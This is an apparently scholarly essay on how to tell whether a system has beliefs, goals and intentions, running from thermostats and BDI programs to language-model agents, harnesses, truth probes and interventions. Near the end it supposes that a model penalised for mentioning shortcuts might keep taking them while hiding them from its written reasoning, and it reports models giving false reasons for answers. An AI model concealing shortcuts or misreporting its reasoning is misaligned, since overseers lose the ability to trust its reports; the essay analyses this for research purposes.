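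Under this definition, an installed thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the device on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding successful behaviour. The training process is an agent, but the finished program, which is what Wooldridge and Jennings wanted to describe, generally isn't if it no longer learns.

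An experimenter can run this test without seeing inside the system, but she has to be able to change its surroundings and let it find out about the change. She also has to decide which variables to include. If she leaves out the cheese and records only the mouse's position, the procedure labels the position as the goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice.

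It is also hard to distinguish a change of policy from an ordinary response to an input. Suppose an engineer gives the thermostat a second sensor, which detects whether the thermostat controls a heater or a cooler, and a rule for each case. When somebody swaps the machines, one could say that the thermostat has adapted its policy, or that it is still following a single policy that covers both cases. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues make this objection in general terms in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), showing that one can draw the same causal model in two ways and that Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in only one of them.

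### Measuring how much a goal explains

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a number. They measure how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The goal alone doesn't determine a prediction, since the system may be more or less competent. For each average score the system could achieve, they therefore take the policy that achieves this score and is otherwise as random as possible. They then use whichever of these policies predicts the system best. For a single decision D with n options, the system's goal-directedness is

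the average of [log π(D) − log (1/n)],

where π(D) is the probability that the best-predicting policy gives to the action the system takes. If there are several decisions, one adds up the results.

In their version of the mouse example there is no ice, and the mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes there eight times out of ten. The best-predicting policy also chooses that side with probability 0.8, so the average of log π(D) is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is therefore −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is equally unlikely to do so by accident.

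They tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. It earns 10 points for being in the goal area, loses 10 for the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else. They calculated the score of the best possible policy in two ways, first using the actual rewards and then searching for whatever goal predicted the policy best:

| Squares in the goal area | Using the actual rewards | Using the best goal found |
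|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal area is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. This explains most of the fall in the second column, though the score rises slightly at the end. The third column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like an agent that wants only those. In the first row, the search found a goal that predicted the policy less well than the actual rewards did, which can happen because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best goal.

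In another experiment the agent made some of its moves at random. When one move in ten was random, it scored 26.1 for the best goal found but only 2.4 for the rewards it had been built to pursue. The goal that best predicts what a system does may therefore not be the one its designer gave it. Part of the reason for the gap may be that the measure models agents as avoiding their worst mistakes, whereas this agent was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else.

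The measure has the same weakness as the other tests when the observer may choose any goal. A deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about the effects of actions, but a system may then get a low score because nobody thought of measuring the effect it was pursuing. They treat the score as evidence about goal-directedness, and a low score need not mean that a system has no goals. They also prove that a system always scores at least as high for the intermediate steps through which it affects a goal as for the goal itself. The score therefore can't distinguish means from ends, which Kenton and colleagues' experiments are designed to do.

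### Five verdicts on a thermostat

The tests disagree about McCarthy's favourite example:

| Test | What the observer must know | Is the thermostat an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | What it has done | Undecided, because the two descriptions are about equally simple |
| Biehl and Virgo | How its internal states change | Yes, if one reads each state as certainty about the temperature and chooses suitable rewards |
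| McGregor and colleagues | What it would do after any series of inputs | It behaves as if it were one, as every system does |
| Kenton and colleagues | How it would adapt if its actions had other effects | No, unless one includes the process that created it |
| MacDermott and colleagues | What it does and what other policies would achieve | It gets the maximum score for keeping the room comfortable |

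Kenton and colleagues mention the 1995 survey only as a broader review, and take from Dennett the idea that agents are moved by reasons. Still, one can compare each test with Wooldridge and Jennings' definition, which requires the *simplest consistent* description. Biehl and Virgo make "consistent" precise but do not ask whether a simpler description exists. MacDermott and colleagues do compare descriptions, but only with pure chance. The thermostat's high score shows that "it wants the room to be comfortable" predicts better than tossing a coin, but not that it predicts better than "on when cold, off when all right". Only Orseau and colleagues compare a goal-based description with a serious alternative, so their test is the closest to the 1995 definition. However, the agent models in their experiments know the whole grid, so the comparison never tests whether the triangle has a mistaken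 belief.

None of the five shows that an attitude is real in any sense beyond meeting these criteria. McGregor and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a "true" agent must satisfy some further condition. Kenton and colleagues come closest to separating real goals from merely useful descriptions, because their criterion can exclude the rock even when "it wants to block the pipe" predicts everything the rock does.

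*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition. It argues that looking for goals in a system's internal states also raises problems, including where to draw the line between systems with goals and those without. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

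The observer's choice of variables would not by itself justify such a strong conclusion. A car's speed also depends on what one measures it against, but is a matter of fact once that is settled. Similarly, once an experimenter has chosen her variables, the mouse either turns round when the ice changes or it doesn't. But there is no agreement about which variables to use for a mouse or a program, as there is about measuring a car's speed against the road. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that one can both measure and change, but the mouse's position and the cheese both qualify, and leaving one out changes what the mouse appears to want.

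## 2022–2026: Beliefs and intentions in language-model agents

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, programmers began to build agents around language models. These models will state their beliefs and plans in English when asked, so finding out what they want seems easier than with a mouse, where an experimenter has to choose what to measure. The agents also keep notes and plans in ordinary sentences, which look more like beliefs and intentions than anything in the programs of the 1990s, though it is less obvious that the sentences explain what the agents do.

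### A model, a loop and a file of notes

A language model is a neural network that calculates how probable each possible next word of a text is. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one after the words "New Orleans is in". A program adds a probable word to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. By itself, a standard model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.

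An agent needs more than this. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the code around the model a harness. Suppose a programmer builds Wooldridge and Jennings' conference assistant in this way:

1. The harness puts together a text containing the owner's request, the available tools, some saved notes and the current plan.
2. The model writes what to do next, such as searching for flights to Sydney.
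3. The harness recognises this as a call to a tool and runs the search.
4. It adds the results to the text, saves a note, and calls the model again.

The loop continues until the model writes that the task is complete.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe an early example, the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. The program records each agent's observations as sentences in a "memory stream". Because the stream soon grows long, a language model scores the memories for importance and selects the relevant ones. From these it writes generalisations about the agent's values and relationships, and then a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident of Smallville, and asked what activities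 they would like.

### Notes and plans compared with earlier stored attitudes

These notes are stored attitudes in the sense that mattered for earlier programs, because the agent reads and changes them. But they affect its actions in a different way:

| | AgentSpeak(L) and similar programs | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a belief | A fact in a fixed notation | An English sentence in a file |
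| How it affects action | The interpreter matches it against the precondition of a plan | The harness copies it into the model's text, and the model responds to the whole text |
| Where plans come from | A library that a programmer wrote | The model writes them |
| What happens to an adopted plan | The interpreter carries it out step by step | The model may follow, revise or ignore it |

Bordini and Moreira could define an AgentSpeak(L) agent's intentions in terms of the plans on its stacks because the interpreter's rules determine what happens to those plans. The same definition doesn't work for the conference assistant's plan file. The file might contain "book the cheapest flight" while the model books a different one, and the harness may have no rule against this.

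We can also look for beliefs outside the notes, in the neural network itself. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between beliefs that are currently active and those a person has even when asleep, such as that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the first kind would be in the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. The second would be in the weights, which are fixed by training. If the assistant's notes list an airline's daily flight to Sydney, but the model learned in training that the airline has closed, reading the notes won't show which information the assistant will act on.

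### "Are we reinventing the wheel?"

Companies often call these systems "agentic AI". In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) objects that this is a new name for the intelligent agents of the 1990s. In one of his examples, from IBM, an agentic system saves energy in a home by coordinating separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances. Researchers had long called this a multi-agent system. Botti fears that developers who don't know the earlier work will repeat its mistakes, for instance by producing many incompatible frameworks before agreeing on standards for communication.

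Botti grants that language models add something important. A traditional BDI agent had a fixed library of plans, whereas a language model can take an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and write the text or code for each. He still thinks the older concepts cover systems built on language models, since such a system must act without constant supervision, respond to changes, take the initiative and deal with other agents. These are the four properties of the weak notion of agency.

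Botti credits Wooldridge and Jennings' 1995 survey with a definition of agents that Jennings and his colleagues published in 1998. That definition refers to "design objectives" and doesn't mention mental attitudes, which Botti discusses separately. Following Dennett, he calls them a useful abstraction for describing a thermostat, which doesn't literally have desires. Elsewhere he remarks that they are explicit data structures in BDI programs. Botti makes a good case that the old vocabulary fits language-model agents, but this doesn't show that the old theories fit them too. For example, Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded or can't succeed. A language-model agent might behave this way one day and not the next.

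In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) quotes Wooldridge and Jennings' warning that "agent" might become a noise term, and cites two papers from one conference as evidence that it has. One paper used the word for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other for programs trained by reward to play games such as hide and seek. As a result, benchmarks for "agents" measure different things, and Bent worries that lawmakers will rely on whichever definition they happen to find.

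She proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must change its environment in a way that others can observe. It must pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and it must maintain some representation of its environment that persists between interactions and influences its decisions. Simple chatbots and static expert systems don't qualify. Systems that do can then be rated as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions:

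| Dimension | Smallville agents | Personal assistant | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the environment | intermediate to advanced | intermediate | threshold |
| Complexity of goals | intermediate | intermediate | threshold |
| Coherence over time | intermediate to advanced | intermediate | intermediate |
| Learning and adaptation | intermediate | threshold | its weakest dimension, since it can't improve with experience |
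| Autonomy | intermediate to advanced | intermediate | intermediate |

Bent presents these ratings as illustrations, and nobody has yet measured the dimensions. She avoids asking whether a system really believes anything. Yet two of her requirements resemble the information attitude and the pro-attitude that Wooldridge and Jennings insisted on. She is stricter than they were in one respect, because Brooks's robots, which they wanted to include, would probably fail her requirements because they have no model of the world.

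Bent also credits the 1995 survey with the first discussion of agency as a spectrum. But a program could become more autonomous and better at learning without anyone thinking of it or building it in terms of belief and intention, so the survey's weak and strong notions of agency are not two points on such a spectrum.

### Putting beliefs and intentions into the prompt

Other researchers have tried to give language models the explicit structure of a BDI agent. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, wrote a formal vocabulary for this purpose. It has terms for beliefs, desires, intentions, plans and the relations between them, so one can record which belief motivated a desire and which desire an intention fulfils. They then gave tasks to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with and without the vocabulary in its prompt.

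The tasks came from a collection of more than 10,000 everyday to-do items, each with where and when people said they would do it. Zuppiroli and colleagues kept 47 items on which people largely agreed and made 13 tests from them. Nine tested whether the model noticed inconsistencies. In two of these, the model with the vocabulary found an inconsistency that the plain model missed, and in the other seven both models reached the same conclusions.

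One of the two successes is open to doubt. The model had to check three pairings of a task with a place. With or without the vocabulary, it recognised that nobody can check into a hotel while at home. It objected to buying water filters while at work only when it had the vocabulary. But an employee can buy water filters by telephone from her desk, so the model without the vocabulary may have been right to accept that pairing.

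The remaining four tests asked the model to describe an agent's reasoning in the new vocabulary. In one, a banking app reports that someone called Ghadeh has requested $250. The model produced a record in which this event leads to a belief about the request, which leads to a desire to pay, which leads to an intention to pay. An engineer can inspect each link. However, the record describes an imaginary agent, and the experiment did not test whether a system that wrote it would then make the payment. Zuppiroli and colleagues call the work a proof of feasibility and acknowledge that the sample is small and that they can't fully separate the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of the prompt's wording.

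They also connected the vocabulary to SEMAS, a rule-based platform that turns such records into beliefs, applies rules to them and writes the results back. In SEMAS the attitudes do control what happens, much as in the older BDI programs. They deliberately left out any rule against incompatible intentions, because an agent may consider several before it commits to one. Bratman would have classed these intentions as desires, since on his account an intention already rules out others that are incompatible with it.

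### Counting theories of belief

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents like those in Smallville have beliefs and desires according to most philosophical theories of what these are. Their argument goes through the theories one by one:

| Theory | What it takes to believe something | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true | Yes |
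| Interpretationism (Davidson, Dennett) | Behaving in a way that others can interpret as rational, given the belief | Yes |
| Representationalism (Fodor) | Having an inner representation with that content, which causes behaviour roughly as common sense expects | Yes |
| Common-sense functionalism (David Lewis) | Having a state that plays the role common sense gives to beliefs | Yes, more or less directly |
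| Wide dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | Having certain dispositions, including dispositions to conscious experience | Borderline, if they are not conscious |
| Psychofunctionalism | Having a state that plays the role described by the science of human cognition | Perhaps not |

Under the first two theories, the party is the evidence that the agent has beliefs and desires. The goal of holding it connects the agent's many conversations that day, which would otherwise have little in common, and Bennett required this kind of unity. But much simpler systems can also satisfy these theories. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on some versions of dispositionalism, a simple program trained by reward could have beliefs. Anyone who thinks this makes the theories too permissive will still think so after learning that language agents also qualify.

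The claim about representationalism is more surprising, because this theory sets the strictest requirements for an agent's internal workings. But the Smallville agents' files contain sentences that have meanings and affect what the agents do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that English is these agents' language of thought.

This is a strong argument that the sentences are representations, but a weaker one that they are beliefs. Fodor's account also requires reasoning to operate on the structure of the sentences, and the harness does not do this with "You desire to plan a party". It passes the sentence to a neural network, which converts it into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. If the network treats the sentence as a part to play, the file describes a character, as an actor's script does. Fodor's third condition, that common-sense generalisations be largely true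 of the system, would have to settle the matter, and testing it requires observing how the agent behaves in many situations.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the language model itself meets key conditions of several theories of what makes an internal state represent something. They treat its dispositions to act as a separate question, so a model could represent the world without being an agent.

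### Evidence of agency instead of a definition

Wooldridge and Jennings defined an agent partly by the usefulness of taking the intentional stance towards it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) treats that usefulness only as evidence of agency. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that its owner can drive but isn't the ability itself. If we can't explain a system well without ascribing beliefs and goals to it, this is evidence that it really is an agent, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

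This change removes an awkward consequence of the 1995 definition, under which a meeting scheduler seemed to stop being an agent once its programmer explained to the users how it worked. In List's view, the explanation would take away one of the users' reasons for thinking the scheduler is an agent, but it would not change what the scheduler is.

List defines an intentional agent as something that can act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent what things are like, and desires represent a state to achieve. A critic might object that a language model has no such states because it only produces text that fits its input. List answers, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that an accurate representation of the world may help a system predict text. Whether a given model has such a representation is largely an empirical question.

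He also answers the objection that talk of beliefs is a useful fiction and only the algorithm is real. We can describe a person as cells and chemicals, and it can still be true that she votes for a party because of what she believes. The comparison shows that a description by algorithms and a description by beliefs can both be true, but not that both are true of a particular language model. Some systems, such as a light switch, have a good low-level description and no interesting higher-level one.

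### Searching the network for beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for beliefs inside a language model because researchers can inspect every number in it, while its only behaviour, as they saw it in 2024, is to produce text. With a human being, researchers have rich behaviour to observe but the brain is largely hidden. Agents that book flights and run code have since given observers much more behaviour to study, but researchers can still inspect the models' internals.

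The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that receives some of the model's activations and nothing else. Researchers train it on sentences whose truth they know, and it learns to judge from the activations alone whether the model was processing a true sentence or a false one. Success suggests that the model marks sentences as true or false internally. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for treating such a mark as a belief, all of which come in degrees:

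- **Accuracy.** The marks are mostly correct on subjects the model should know about.
- **Coherence.** They fit together logically, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its mark.
- **Uniformity.** The model marks truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on the marks when it works out what to write.

Experiments show that a probe can classify sentences as true or false accurately without detecting truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that scored well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Some training on other negated sentences did not help.

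Burns and colleagues had trained probes for coherence instead, which does not require knowing the right answers. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even, so a model that gives both possibilities a high probability is incoherent. This method also failed when the sentences changed. Many properties besides truth are roughly coherent, including being believed by most Westerners, so a probe with coherent outputs may be recording other people's opinions that the model does not share.

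Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern marking truth could differ even between closely related groups of sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence that models lack uniformity, meaning a single way of representing truth. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it mainly lets researchers find out what a model believes on subjects where they don't know the answer. A failure of uniformity would therefore show that a model's beliefs are hard to read, but not that the model has none.

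Testing the condition of use requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, and changed the activations that seemed to mark it as true to mark it as false. If the model's answers then get systematically worse, it was using those activations. Chalmers reports a clear case from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. A probe could detect from the network's activations whether a given square held a black piece. When the researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece on that square.

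Probes and interventions correspond to different parts of the older accounts. A probe tests for information in Rosenschein's sense, which a machine can have without using it. An intervention tests whether the machine uses it. The Othello network passes both tests for the position of a piece, but nobody has shown both for a language model's beliefs in general. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that it is hard to predict how a false belief should change a model's output without knowing the model's goal, since an honest speaker and a liar both benefit from knowing the truth.

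Other interventions have given mixed results. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. Yet when later researchers gave it a sentence beginning "Rome has a tower called", it did not complete the sentence with the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally do both.

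### Why goals are harder to find than beliefs

Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logger", a system that would list an AI system's attitudes as they occur. An entry might show that a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and therefore has the goal of making that move. He stresses that the log must identify the attitude as well as its content, because a system that represents a war may believe that one has broken out or may be aiming to start one.

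Existing methods do not clearly separate a language model's beliefs, desires and intentions. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of the company's models that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. The pattern seems to represent the bridge, but it isn't a belief or a desire about it. Researchers can train probes to detect something like belief by using sentences known to be true or false. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need examples in which they already knew the model's goal.

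Rosenschein and Kaelbling faced a similar difficulty in the 1980s and had to supply a machine's ultimate goal themselves. Intentions are harder still, because they must also last. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should cohere over time. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), these beliefs are much less stable than those of people or animals. A change in the surrounding text easily alters them, and a model may take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it. An agent's written notes may supply some of the stability the model lacks.

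### Quasi-beliefs and their critics

Chalmers proposes a way to continue this research without first deciding whether machines have minds. He speaks of *generalised* attitudes, which include a thermostat's representation of the temperature and its goal of 70 degrees. His later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that quasi-belief is defined exactly as interpretationists such as Dennett define belief. Chalmers, however, offers the definition as the meaning of a new word, not as a theory of what beliefs are.

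The new word lets engineers discuss what a model quasi-believes while philosophers continue to disagree. Wooldridge and Jennings did something similar when they called attitudes abstraction tools. The new word also has the same problems as the old definition. Two observers who assign different quasi-beliefs to the same model face the same difficulty as Brown and Jones, who interpreted Ella differently but predicted her equally well.

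*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan 2022) warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Shanahan denied that a bare language model really knows anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein quote this argument and reply that it confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people form true beliefs because these help them do so. The reply shows that a system trained to predict words *could* have beliefs, but it doesn't refute Shanahan's advice to use such language carefully.

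*AI and World Models* (2026) states flatly that there are no beliefs inside a language model. It argues that people attribute thoughts to anything that can hold a partly sensible conversation, and that this habit is highly unreliable. That is a good reason to distrust impressions of a chatbot, but experiments like the one with Othello don't rely on them. *AI and World Models* also cites as accurate a model's statement that it has no awareness or subjective intentions. But a company can train a model to say this or the opposite, so the denial is no better evidence than a claim of awareness would be.

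Philosophers have raised two further objections. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems, which would undermine the second row of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's table but not the third. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models cannot plausibly have the intentions needed to give their words meaning, although people can still learn true things from those words. If this is right, the airline's assistant means nothing when it confirms Smith's seat, but under Singh's rules for messages the airline would still owe him the seat.

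### Does the written plan cause the action?

An agent's plan is the best candidate for its intention, so it matters whether the plan makes a difference to what the agent does. List considers a mental state the difference-making cause of an action if the person would not perform the action without that state and would still perform it with that state in other similar circumstances. His example is someone who raises her arm in a committee because she intends to vote yes.

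One could test the conference assistant in the same way. Suppose its plan is to book the cheapest flight, and an experimenter changes only the word "flight" in the file to "train". If the assistant then books a train, the plan determined the booking. If it still books the flight, the booking came from something else, perhaps the owner's original request or a decision the network had reached before it wrote the plan. Deleting the plan is a less informative test, because the model may write the same one again. A program like PRS doesn't need such an experiment, because its interpreter performs only the actions that its stored intentions call for.

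There is good evidence that a model's written account of its reasoning can be a poor guide to what it does. Chalmers cites 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models often gave false reasons for their answers. He adds that written reasoning is probably very incomplete even when it is accurate.

Training could make the written reasoning even less reliable. If a developer penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts without taking any fewer. Someone who read only its reasoning would then conclude that it had given them up. A PRS agent's stack can't differ from its conduct in this way.

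A language-model agent's written plan may still guide its actions even when its written reasoning is unfaithful. The plan may leave out one shortcut and still determine the other steps. Testing this would require editing the plan and checking which of the agent's steps change.

Even a plan that passes this test might be just an instruction the model wrote for itself a moment ago. For Bratman, an intention also has to resist reconsideration, lead the agent to try again after a failure, and not extend to mere side effects. Researchers can test for all three. They could make the first flight sell out and see whether the assistant looks for another. If the trip will use up the travel budget, they could arrange an unexpected discount and check that the assistant doesn't look for another way to spend the money. They can also restore the same notes and repeat the trial a thousand times, which they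 couldn't do with a human agent like the bomber in Bratman's example.

If the assistant did persist, it might be because the harness puts the plan back in front of the model at every step. The assistant might then have a lasting intention even though the model alone would not. List similarly attributes free will to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer that runs it. Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent that people talk to as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than as the model or the hardware. On either view, someone who asks what "the AI" intends has to specify whether they mean the network or the assistant that a programmer has built around it.
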